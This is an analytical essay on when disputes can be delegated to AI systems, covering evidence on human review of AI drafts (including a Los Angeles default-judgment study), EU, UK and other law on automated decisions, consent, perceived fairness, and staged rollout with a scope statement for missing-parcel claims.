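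Reviewers can reject a machine's advice often and still fail to catch its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave AI recommendations on hiring or lending to about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased.

Reviewers have missed errors in real systems too. Investigators completed many of the MiDAS fraud findings that Michigan later reversed. New York issued mistaken bus-lane tickets even though the city says a person checks each one.

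### Debt cases in Los Angeles

The most encouraging evidence comes from default judgments, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't respond to a claim. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Los Angeles court, which handles as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year from debt collectors. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against a file that averages 55 pages.

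That review misses a lot. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had given judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

The researchers then built an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cited the passage or table in the file that supported its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Only some of the students, chosen at random, saw the recommendations. The table averages the published accuracy figures for seven requirements.

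| Who decided | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| The assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

Students with the assistant were also 26% faster. This is good evidence that a language model can improve a person's work. The evidence that a person improves the model's work is much weaker, because the students added only about one percentage point to what the assistant achieved alone, and that gain was not statistically significant.

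Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the students finished only one point ahead of the assistant, so they must also have gone against roughly 3% or more of its correct recommendations. In the example of 1,000 drafts, a reviewer who wrongly changed correct drafts at that rate would add about 28 errors.

Few cases had serious defects. Students without the assistant rejected eight of 11, and students with it rejected nine, a difference too small to show that the assistant prevents the worst outcomes. The students were also new to the work and the tool, and people may check less carefully after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court, which should help show whether they do.

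### Green's critique

Many governments treat a human reviewer as the condition that makes an automated system acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for such oversight and argued that it can make matters worse. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. They accept bad advice and override good advice, and training and explanations don't reliably fix this.
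2. A rule that requires a human reviewer therefore doesn't prevent the harm that worried people in the first place.
3. The rule still reassures the public and officials, so an agency can adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to improve or reject.
4. When the system does harm somebody, the blame falls on the clerk who approved the output instead of the managers who bought the system.

Some guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign that oversight is meaningful. Green replies that if officials trust an algorithm only with many overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. Overrides can also do harm. He cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail.

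Much of this evidence, however, concerns predictions. A judge can't check in a file whether a defendant will reoffend. Most disputes concern the past. If a draft says that a debtor last paid in December 2022 and cites page 2, the reviewer can turn to page 2. The Los Angeles students did this kind of checking, and they did better with the machine's help than without it. The six missed defects also show that the human process this kind of review would replace was not careful.

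That reply is strong against the first step in disputes where the reviewer can check the answer, but it does little against the third and fourth. Under a law that required only "human review", an attorney with four minutes per file would qualify as readily as a student with ten minutes and a checklist. Green too would keep human review, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of it works, publish that evidence, and get public approval before they use the system. The Los Angeles experiment is an example of the evidence he asks for.

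### A judge with 1,000 decisions to approve

A one-afternoon experiment can't reproduce the pressure of a daily caseload. In a Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions will inevitably approve them because of economic and time pressures. He also wondered how carefully judges will check the decisions as their confidence in the programs grows.

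In Los Angeles, research assistants who carefully applied the legal requirements took 14.1 minutes per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 235 hours, or about six working weeks, compared with 67 hours at the court's pace of four minutes per case. A court that bought the system to clear a backlog would have reason to prefer the faster reviewer, and the parties would bear the consequences of any errors that reviewer missed.

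Judges may also hand more of their work to AI than anyone intended. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan, most of whom received an assistant called JudgeGPT. In most prompts the judges only asked for information, but in about a fifth they gave it substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge. Training on the tool moved judges towards safer uses, such as improving text. The trial didn't test whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes.

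### People who never ask

Review on request can catch a mistake only if someone asks for it, and few people do. At the rates that POPLA reports for private parking, 10,000 charges would lead to 64 appeals and about 32 cancellations. Nobody knows how many of the 9,936 unappealed charges are wrong.

Benefit appeals show a similar pattern. The two reversal rates in *Mathews* imply that only about 6% of people reached a hearing.

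A low appeal rate doesn't show that people are satisfied. In Michigan, appeals had resolved few of the fraud cases, yet the agency's own review later reversed most of the findings that its computer had made alone. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond, and the audit found that some of those who didn't had judgments against them that the law didn't allow. Failing to answer a lawsuit isn't the same as failing to appeal, but in both cases people who don't respond may have a good defence.

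Green objects that review on request relies on people to act after a decision has already harmed them, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so. A tenant may not read English well enough to understand the decision, or may be too ill to request a review in time.

Even a well-informed person can have a good reason not to appeal. Suppose a driver can pay £35 now, or appeal and owe £70 if he loses. If he has a 60% chance of winning, appealing costs him £28 on average. That saves him £7 but takes an evening of collecting photographs and filling in forms, and many people would rather pay.

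Businesses that handle hundreds of disputes don't face the same difficulty, so review on request can make a fair system unfair. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrong decisions favour landlords and 25 favour tenants. If landlords challenge 80% of the mistakes against them, tenants challenge 20%, and the reviewer corrects every mistake she sees, 20 mistakes against tenants and five against landlords will remain.

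For the same reasons, a steady appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy. In Pakistan, a district with a typical share of judges trained on JudgeGPT resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases than one with no trained judges, and appeals per resolved case did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. But Mehmood and colleagues can't yet see how many appeals succeed, because higher courts may take years to decide them. Litigants who never noticed an error also would not have appealed.

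### What makes a review real

Reviewers need enough time and the power to change the result. The Los Angeles students had more time than the court's staff and rejected more defective cases, but they also had a checklist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. That power alone is not enough. Participants in Agudo's experiment could change the AI's assessment with a click, but when the AI was wrong, most failed to reach the right answer.

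Requiring reviewers to form a view before they see the draft is more promising, but when Agudo and colleagues tested this, the benefit largely disappeared once participants saw the assessment. Of those who judged first, 66% were right about the misleading case, but only 43% were still right after they had seen the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Among those who saw the assessment first, 34% were right at that step, and the difference between 43% and 34% was not statistically significant.

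Forming a view before seeing the algorithm's had better results in an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe. Participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and the most accurate group made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. The evidence for this approach is therefore mixed.

An office could keep more of the benefit by recording the reviewer's first view and sending any disagreement with the draft to a second person, instead of letting the first reviewer change her mind. Neither experiment tested that arrangement. It would also take a lot of staff time, because a reviewer who reads the whole file without the draft has already done most of the work of deciding the case.

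An office can test whether reviewers are paying attention by adding drafts it knows to be wrong to the queue, counting how many a reviewer catches, and removing the rest before they reach anyone. If she catches 40 out of 100, her true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, since a wrong date is much easier to spot than a missing video. Agudo and colleagues used deliberate errors to measure performance, but neither they nor Worledge and colleagues tested whether expecting such errors makes a reviewer more careful.

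An AI's explanations can help reviewers or mislead them. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Worledge and colleagues therefore had their assistant cite passages that the reviewer could check. But their experiment compared using this assistant with using none, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations.

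The losing party needs reasons she can contest. A buyer who reads "The carrier scanned the parcel as delivered at 14:05 on 3 May" knows that her neighbour's video from that afternoon matters, which she could not learn from "Your claim does not meet our criteria". Showing both parties the draft before the reviewer signs it would help even more, but the AI Arbitrator does not do this. The reviewer would then have the parties' knowledge of the facts as well as the file. None of these experiments included parties who could respond, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

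### When review is enough

Suppose a housing body would accept 20 wrong decisions per 1,000, but its AI system produces 50 wrong drafts per 1,000. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct drafts, she must correct 79% of the wrong ones to meet the target. If she wrongly changes 3%, which is roughly what the Los Angeles figures suggest, she can't meet the target even by correcting every wrong draft. The body therefore has to measure both rates before claiming that prior approval makes the category suitable.

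Prior approval is most likely to work where checking an answer takes much less time than finding it. A system that takes arrival times from passengers' letters might be too unreliable to decide claims alone, but a clerk can compare each time with the airport's log in seconds. Review on request suits disputes where both sides will notice a mistake, can easily challenge it and can wait for the correction. A dispute over a refund for £40 headphones could meet those conditions if the marketplace put a review button next to the decision and told the buyer which record it had relied on.

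Neither safeguard works for disputes where competent reviewers disagree about the right answer, as they may about "reasonable redress", because the reviewer has nothing firm to check the draft against. Both also fail when nobody realises that a missing fact matters, such as that a baby sleeps in the damp room. Review on request comes too late for a tenant who has already lost her home.

ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, recommends testing whether human oversight prevents harm and not relying on it if the tests show that it doesn't. An institution whose oversight fails the test can still give the reviewer more time. For the damp flat, she might need to read the whole file, phone the tenant and ask who lives there. By then she is deciding the case herself, and the institution is paying for a human decision as well as the machine's draft.

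## What do the law and the parties' consent permit?

The sixth criterion for delegation is legal permission, because even an accurate and well-supervised system can be unlawful. Few countries permit or prohibit delegation in a single statute. Whether it is lawful usually depends on who runs the process, whether the outcome is binding, how much a human contributes, and what the parties agreed to.

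### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU read this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects.

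The article has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards.
- The person gives explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 limits machine decisions less than it appears to. It protects people but not companies, so an incorporated builder can't invoke it in a construction dispute. It also doesn't define "similarly significant" effects, and a decision about a small refund may not qualify. Because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation has a reason to add a human signature to avoid it.

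The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. The agency only calculated a credit score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that the calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an office whose staff sign almost every machine draft might be making automated decisions, though the SCHUFA case did not concern disputes.

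The contract exception may soon become wider. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations rely on it even where a person could have made the decision instead. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that national governments had agreed their position on the broader package of changes in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position. The existing text applies until those talks finish.

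### Which systems are "high-risk"?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits AI in dispute resolution but classifies some of it as high-risk. Point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk those systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts, and systems for use "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Developers and users of high-risk systems have duties on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

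The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets this. No final version seems to have appeared, since Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft on 12 November. The table gives some examples from the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

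| What the system does for a court | Class |
|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims, or orders to pay an undisputed debt | High-risk |
| Groups similar claims by their facts, finds past decisions and suggests text for the ruling | High-risk |
| Suggests which precedents apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Recommends whether to admit a claim, even if staff check later | High-risk |
| Sorts claims by area of law | Exempt, as narrow or preparatory work |
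| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it has overlooked | Exempt, as an improvement to human work |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Outside |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload | Outside |

The second row describes a system much like Frauke, the tool that Frankfurt's local court tested on flight-delay claims. A tool that only extracted and grouped the facts could qualify for an exemption. But the Commission assesses connected components together, so adding suggested text for the judgment makes the whole system high-risk.

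These classes don't reflect how hard a task is or how much damage an error could do. Ordering payment of an undisputed debt is among the simplest tasks a court has, but it counts as high-risk. Building a timeline from contested evidence doesn't count as high-risk, although a judge who starts from a timeline that omits a letter in evidence may never look for that letter.

For ADR, the risk class also depends on whether the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitration award normally does, while a voluntary settlement or a recommendation that either side can reject does not. An outcome that binds only one side, such as the trader, is enough. The same software, with the same error rate, can therefore be high-risk at one ombudsman's office and not at another. This makes some sense, because a buyer who rejects a recommendation keeps her claim. But many people will treat an official-looking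 recommendation as final, and the body that issued it will have avoided the high-risk duties.

### A signature doesn't change the class

Under the draft guidelines, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. So a developer can't avoid the high-risk duties by requiring a person to approve each output. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system does narrow or preparatory work.

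A system that drafts awards for an arbitrator to sign, as the AI Arbitrator does, would therefore be high-risk if the Act applied to it, but it is unclear whether it does. The Act can apply outside the EU when someone uses a system's output inside it, and Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft doesn't explain what this means for arbitration. The answer could depend on the legal seat of the arbitration, the arbitrator's home, or the country where the winner hopes to collect the money.

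Wolters Kluwer also objects that the Commission treats arbitration institutions as the bodies that resolve disputes, when they usually only administer cases and leave the merits to the arbitrators. That is a fair description of traditional arbitration, but it fits the AI Arbitrator less well, because the institution supplies the system that analyses the issues and writes the first draft.

The Act does not explicitly ban AI judges. Its preamble states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble only helps courts interpret the articles. The articles require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which is less strict than requiring a judge to approve every decision.

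The high-risk duties for dispute resolution apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By that October, only one of the technical standards that developers can use to show compliance had appeared, the one on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns against counting on another postponement, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of waiting for the standards.

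Systems already in use before that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate provision covers public authorities. A private arbitration body that launched its system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules by avoiding significant design changes. That gives it a reason to postpone improvements, even though the system will need correcting.

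### Consumer disputes outside court

*Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) gives the most direct permission for machine decisions in the EU. It amends the rules for bodies that resolve consumer disputes outside court. If such a body uses "automated means" in its decision-making, it must tell the parties in advance, clearly and accessibly. The parties can then ask for a review of the outcome by a natural person from the same body, who must be independent, impartial and suitably expert.

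The directive's duties apply to all automated means in the decision-making process, whether or not the system is high-risk. This includes fixed rules that a person wrote, which the AI Act generally leaves out. The duties also cover decisions about whether to take a case. An ombudsman whose software rejects complaints at intake therefore owes the complainant notice and a review, even if people decide every complaint that gets through.

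In effect, the directive accepts review on request as a sufficient safeguard for consumer ADR, though national law can be stricter. The directive sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the ADR body to publish an error rate or to tell the reviewer to look at new evidence. Since few people ask for a review of any decision, a body could comply and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected.

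Directive (EU) 2025/2647, which amends the ADR framework for consumer disputes, has been in force since 19 January 2026, according to the European Association of Private International Law's post *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes*. National governments have until 20 March 2028 to pass the necessary laws and must apply them from 20 September 2028.

### One refund, two decisions

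Suppose in late 2028 a buyer in Vienna pays €45 for headphones that never arrive. The carrier has logged a delivery, so the seller's software refuses a refund. She complains to an ADR body, which also uses software. The table shows which rules apply at each stage, assuming that a person takes part only if she asks for one.

| Decision | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, high-risk | Consumer ADR directive |
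|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's software refuses the refund | Only if the effect on her is legal or similarly significant | No, because the seller is a party | No |
| The ADR body's AI recommends a refund | Probably not, since either side can reject it | No | Notice and review |
| The ADR body's AI rejects her claim, with binding effect | Yes | Yes | Notice and review |
| A fixed-rule program rejects her claim, with binding effect | Yes | No | Notice and review |

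Human approval has different effects under the three laws. If a member of staff approved each draft after a real examination, Article 22 would no longer apply, but nothing in the other two columns would change.

The rules protect the buyer least when the seller itself decides the dispute, and many buyers never receive any other decision. Because she can challenge the seller's decision elsewhere, lighter rules are reasonable, but only if she knows that the ADR body exists and is willing to fill in another form.

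The seller may also refuse to take part, since ADR remains voluntary unless national law or a contract makes it compulsory. Under the new directive, the ADR body has to invite the seller, who normally has 20 working days to reply. If the seller doesn't reply, the body may treat the silence as a refusal and close the case, however good the AI is. At least two in five online purchases by EU residents are from traders outside the EU, according to the European Parliament and Council of the EU. Disputes over those purchases can go to ADR only if the buyer and seller jointly request it.

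Suppose she bought the headphones through a large marketplace, which suspends her account because it thinks her refund claim was false. The EU's Digital Services Act would probably apply. It requires online platforms, except small ones, to handle complaints about decisions such as removing a listing or suspending an account for breach of their terms. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on those complaints and bars platforms from making them solely by automated means. The buyer would therefore be entitled to human involvement if she complained about the suspension, though perhaps not in the dispute over her €45.

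### France, Spain, Britain and China

France restricts private dispute services more tightly. A 2019 reform bars online mediation, conciliation and arbitration services from relying solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses any such processing needs the parties' express consent and must explain the processing rules to any party who asks. The fully automated decisions in the table would be unlawful there, even if the buyer preferred them.

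Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 sets limits by type of task. Court software may act without a person intervening in each case when the step is simple and needs no legal interpretation, such as numbering a file or archiving it once the legal conditions are met. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act sets a similar test. In Spain, software may also draft a judicial decision, but the draft has no effect until the competent official validates it, and that official must be free to change all of it.

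By contrast, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition in Article 22 with permission, provided the organisation informs the person, hears their side, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so signing off a decision without reviewing it should not count.

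That permission doesn't cover every British dispute. A shop could let software refuse a £40 refund, but the Traffic Management Act 2004 requires parking adjudicators to meet the eligibility conditions for a judicial appointment, which only a person can do. In the damp flat dispute, the Housing Act 1996 requires the ombudsman to decide what is, in the ombudsman's own opinion, fair in all the circumstances. AI could help prepare either decision, but Parliament would probably have to change the law before AI could make one.

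China's Supreme People's Court went furthest in a 2022 opinion that bars AI from deciding cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. The opinion leaves responsibility for the judgment with the judge and lets users decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. Better test results could justify a wider scope statement in Britain, but they would not lift the Chinese ban.

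### Will a court enforce an award made by AI?

A party that wins an arbitration but doesn't get paid has to ask a court for help. If the loser's assets are abroad, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention of 1958, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce one another's arbitral awards. Article V lets a court refuse on a short list of grounds, and four of them could matter for an award made by AI:

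- The arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The losing party could not present its case.
- The tribunal or the procedure was not what the parties had agreed.
- Enforcement would violate the public policy of the country where the winner seeks it.

The Convention doesn't define an arbitrator, but some national laws do. The French rules for domestic arbitration and the Dutch arbitration act both reserve the role for natural persons. A court that applied such a law could hold that a machine's decision is not an award. The Convention also covers awards by "permanent arbitral bodies", which are not individuals, and supporters of AI arbitration could cite this in response. That argument is weak because the drafters had in mind institutions whose decisions people made.

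A human arbitrator's signature reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In April 2025, the consumer in *LaPaglia v. Valve* asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of the games company, alleging that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to ChatGPT. The consumer argued that the parties had agreed to a decision by a person. Whether or not the allegation is true, an open agreement to use AI, like the one in the American Arbitration Association's rules, is a good defence against this type of challenge.

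The parties' consent is a weaker defence against the other grounds for challenging an award. A court can raise public policy on its own initiative, whatever the parties signed. If the AI introduces a legal authority that neither side mentioned and the arbitrator adopts it, the losing party can object that it had no chance to respond. The AI Arbitrator is open to this objection because the parties never see its analysis or draft. But human arbitrators don't usually circulate drafts either, and courts tend to read all these grounds narrowly, so most such challenges would probably fail.

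Nobody can reliably estimate the risk yet, because the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026 and the Canadian decision against an award is only one case. But even a modest risk matters commercially. If the chance of refusal were 10%, for example, the expected value of a $20,000 award would fall by $2,000, which could easily be more than the cheaper process saved.

### Vos's case for consent

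Vos thinks a machine may resolve a dispute if both sides freely agree to it and understand what they are agreeing to. Otherwise, each side keeps the right to a human judge. He connects that right with Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not contain the word "human", which was unnecessary when it was drafted in 1950. It requires an independent tribunal "established by law" and a fair hearing, which has traditionally meant that somebody listens to the argument and answers for the result. One could argue that a well-tested program is more independent than a judge with career concerns, but the European Court of Human Rights would have to decide how far a machine can meet the other requirements.

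The Court's case law leaves room for a machine to make the first decision. The Court has long accepted that a body which falls short of Article 6 may decide first, as long as the case can then go to a court with power to reconsider the facts and the law. This fits Vos's pension example, where a judge remains the last resort. A machine decision open to a full human rehearing therefore needs less consent than a final one.

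The opposing argument is that a quick, reliable decision serves people better than none. Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, argues in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) that people with a legal problem mostly want it solved. A right to a human judge is of little use to someone who can't afford a lawyer and will never get a hearing.

A strict consent rule protects each party's right to a human judge, but it has a serious problem because both parties have to agree. A seller who owes a buyer €45 can refuse to let AI decide the dispute and keep her money, knowing that she won't pay for a court case.

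The "better than nothing" argument holds only if the decisions are reliable, which each institution would have to show for its own disputes. Any government with a long enough backlog could also use the argument to justify withdrawing judges from poor people's cases while keeping them for everyone who can pay.

Long waits for a judge also weaken consent. An injured claimant who has stopped earning can't choose very freely between a quick machine assessment and a two-year wait for a judge. The longer the wait, the more people will accept the machine assessment and the less freely they will have chosen it, so an institution shouldn't cite a high rate of consent as proof that people trust its system.

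### Consent in the small print

Most consumers agree to a seller's dispute process by clicking through terms that the seller's lawyers wrote, and they rarely know what those terms contain. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau surveyed credit-card holders for its *Arbitration Study* (2015), more than three-quarters did not know whether their agreement had an arbitration clause. Among those whose agreements had one, fewer than 7% realised that they couldn't sue in court.

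American courts generally enforce such clauses anyway. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court enforced one against a couple who disputed $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free. If a seller's terms named an AI arbitrator instead of a human one, a buyer might well be bound by that clause even if she never noticed it.

European law is stricter. Under the UK's Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause can't bind a consumer for a money claim of £5,000 or less, so a clause that sent the claim for the missing headphones to an AI arbitrator would fail. Under the EU's consumer ADR directive of 2013, an agreement made before the dispute can't take away the consumer's right to go to court. An imposed decision binds her only if she knew in advance that it would be binding and specifically accepted this.

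In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights likewise held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because she could not compete professionally without it. The arbitration therefore had to meet the standards of Article 6. Someone buying headphones has less at stake than a career and can usually go to another shop. But if every large marketplace used the same clause, the shopper would have little real choice.

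Consent given after a dispute has begun is more genuine but much harder to get from both sides. It would be better for the trader to commit in advance and the consumer to choose once she has a problem, so that the trader could not block the AI's decision but the consumer could still avoid it. The 2013 directive already allows for the trader's side of this arrangement, because national law can make ADR decisions binding on traders without their specific acceptance.

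Her choice also has to be informed. The new directive requires the ADR body to tell her that it uses automated means. It would be more useful to tell her how long each route takes, what a reviewer would look at, and the error rate in disputes like hers, because without the error rate she doesn't know the main risk she is accepting.

### Do people think a machine is fair?

People generally rate human judges as fairer than AI judges, but the procedure also affects their ratings. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings under a human or an AI judge. With everything else equal, the human judge scored higher. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and its decision was easier to interpret. An AI that offered these could seem as fair as a human judge who did not.

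The gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the decision to be than with distinctively human qualities such as empathy. If so, published evidence of accuracy could win over some doubters, and they would have good reason to refuse a system without it.

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants. They recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complex, so a claim for missing headphones is a safer place to start than a complaint about mould from a mother whose child has a cough.

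Participants in both studies only imagined a case, so they had not actually waited a year, paid a lawyer or lost to an AI. Both studies were also done before most people had used a capable language model, so attitudes may have changed in either direction since.

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) tested how fair people find decisions made by different mixtures of human and machine in school admissions, refugee relocation and predictive policing. Participants rated decisions fairest when a person was heavily involved and used a machine's prediction, and least fair when the machine decided alone. This helps to explain why lawmakers like to keep a person in the process. It also creates a temptation to add a human signature because it may make a decision look fairer, even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. A party who agrees to AI because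 a person will sign the decision should know how long that person will spend on the file.

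## How is the boundary set, watched and moved?

Once an institution has found a suitable category of disputes, it has to write down the category's limits, introduce the system in stages and keep checking that the category is suitable. It should decide what result would justify each step before it sees the figures, because a manager who wants to clear a backlog can find a reason to proceed in almost any results.

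### A scope statement for missing parcels

A marketplace might begin with this scope statement, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Disputes | The buyer says that nothing from the order arrived. The whole order cost £100 or less. |
| Parties | One private buyer and one business seller, both in the UK. |
| Evidence | The order, the payment record and the carrier's tracking history. Both sides can see all three and have five days to comment. |
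| Outcomes | A full refund or no refund. |
| Exclusions | Damaged goods, medicines, alleged fraud and the suspension of anyone's account. |
| Escalation | A person decides if either side asks, if separate evidence contradicts the tracking history, or if the system's confidence falls below the tested threshold. |
| Review | Either side can ask for a free review within 30 days. The reviewer can change the result. |
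| System | Only the model and instructions that passed the tests. |
| Stopping | All claims go back to people after 12 confirmed errors in a monthly sample of 200. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after launch, unless the marketplace renews the statement. |

The limit applies to the whole order because a buyer could otherwise split a £300 order into three claims. Claims for damaged goods are excluded because they rely on photographs that a buyer can fake. Claims involving alleged fraud are also excluded, so a seller can delay a refund by alleging fraud. The marketplace should therefore count how often each seller alleges fraud.

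### From closed cases to live decisions

The first test uses closed cases, with a sample large enough to tell an acceptable error rate from an unacceptable one. The marketplace should keep some of these cases from its developers until they have finished the AI's instructions. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the instructions until the AI gets those particular cases right.

The next step tests the system on claims as they arrive. It decides every new claim that fits the scope statement, but people still decide those claims as before, and nobody handling a claim sees the system's result. Where the two decisions differ, a second person decides without knowing which decision came from the system.

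Suppose the marketplace accepts an error rate of up to 3%, and the system makes 30 errors in 1,500 silent decisions. The observed rate is 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, so the system passes. With 36 errors, the observed rate would be 2.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.2%, so the system would fail.

Silent running doesn't affect buyers or sellers. The drafts first affect real claims at the third stage, prior approval. The marketplace can then measure how many planted errors the reviewers catch and how many sound drafts they make worse. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document how reviewers test for accuracy and bias, and expects reviewers to have enough independence to challenge decisions.

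The marketplace should switch from prior approval to review on request only after meeting criteria it set in advance. These might include three months of prior approval in which the drafts' error rate stayed below the limit, no group of users with clearly worse results, and enough staff to handle the expected requests. A low rate of changes by reviewers shouldn't count, since it may only mean that they have stopped reading the drafts.

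After that, the marketplace can relax its limits on value, parties and evidence one at a time. If it raised the value limit to £200, admitted overseas sellers and accepted photographs in the same month, it couldn't tell which change had caused a rise in errors. Even one change can bring others with it. A £200 limit, for example, admits more disputes about phones, which may attract more fraud than cheaper items such as socks.

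Newly admitted claims should go through silent running and prior approval themselves, with their figures kept separate from those for older claims. If the system gets 10% of 1,000 new claims wrong and 3% of 9,000 old ones, the combined error rate is 3.7%, only 0.7 percentage points above the rate for old claims. Narrowing the scope should be easier than widening it. One person should be able to take a type of claim away from the system the same day, without waiting for a large sample.

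### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government uses a score to determine how much human involvement an automated decision requires. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire before it launches a system that makes or supports decisions about the public. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions such as consultation and audit trails, worth up to 77.

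| Level | Share of the risk points | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system alone |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | The system alone |
| III, high impact | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision |
| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision |

The last column follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the same division but added a requirement for people to take part in quality assurance at Levels I and II. It also required departments to test for accuracy, which the 2023 text did not mention, and to record complaints and human overrides. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI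 in government* lists the main improvements as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

Canada's Employment Insurance programme generates about 300,000 tasks a year in which staff recalculate someone's benefit after new information arrives. Employment and Social Development Canada built a model that predicts whether a recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it can close the "no change" cases. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model 30 points and puts it at Level I, where it may decide without direct human involvement.

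| Source of the points | Points |
|---|---|
| Data, such as the use of personal information and links to other computer systems | 18 |
| Effects of the decision, including how long they last and whether they are reversible | 7 |
| Partial rather than full automation | 2 |
| Slower service if the department doesn't use the system | 2 |
| The type of benefit | 1 |

More than half of the score therefore comes from how the system handles data, and less than a quarter from how a decision affects people. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, but the current one is similarly balanced, with up to 55 points for data and 52 for impact. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18% of the maximum. The score would have to nearly triple, to about 87, for the system to reach Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

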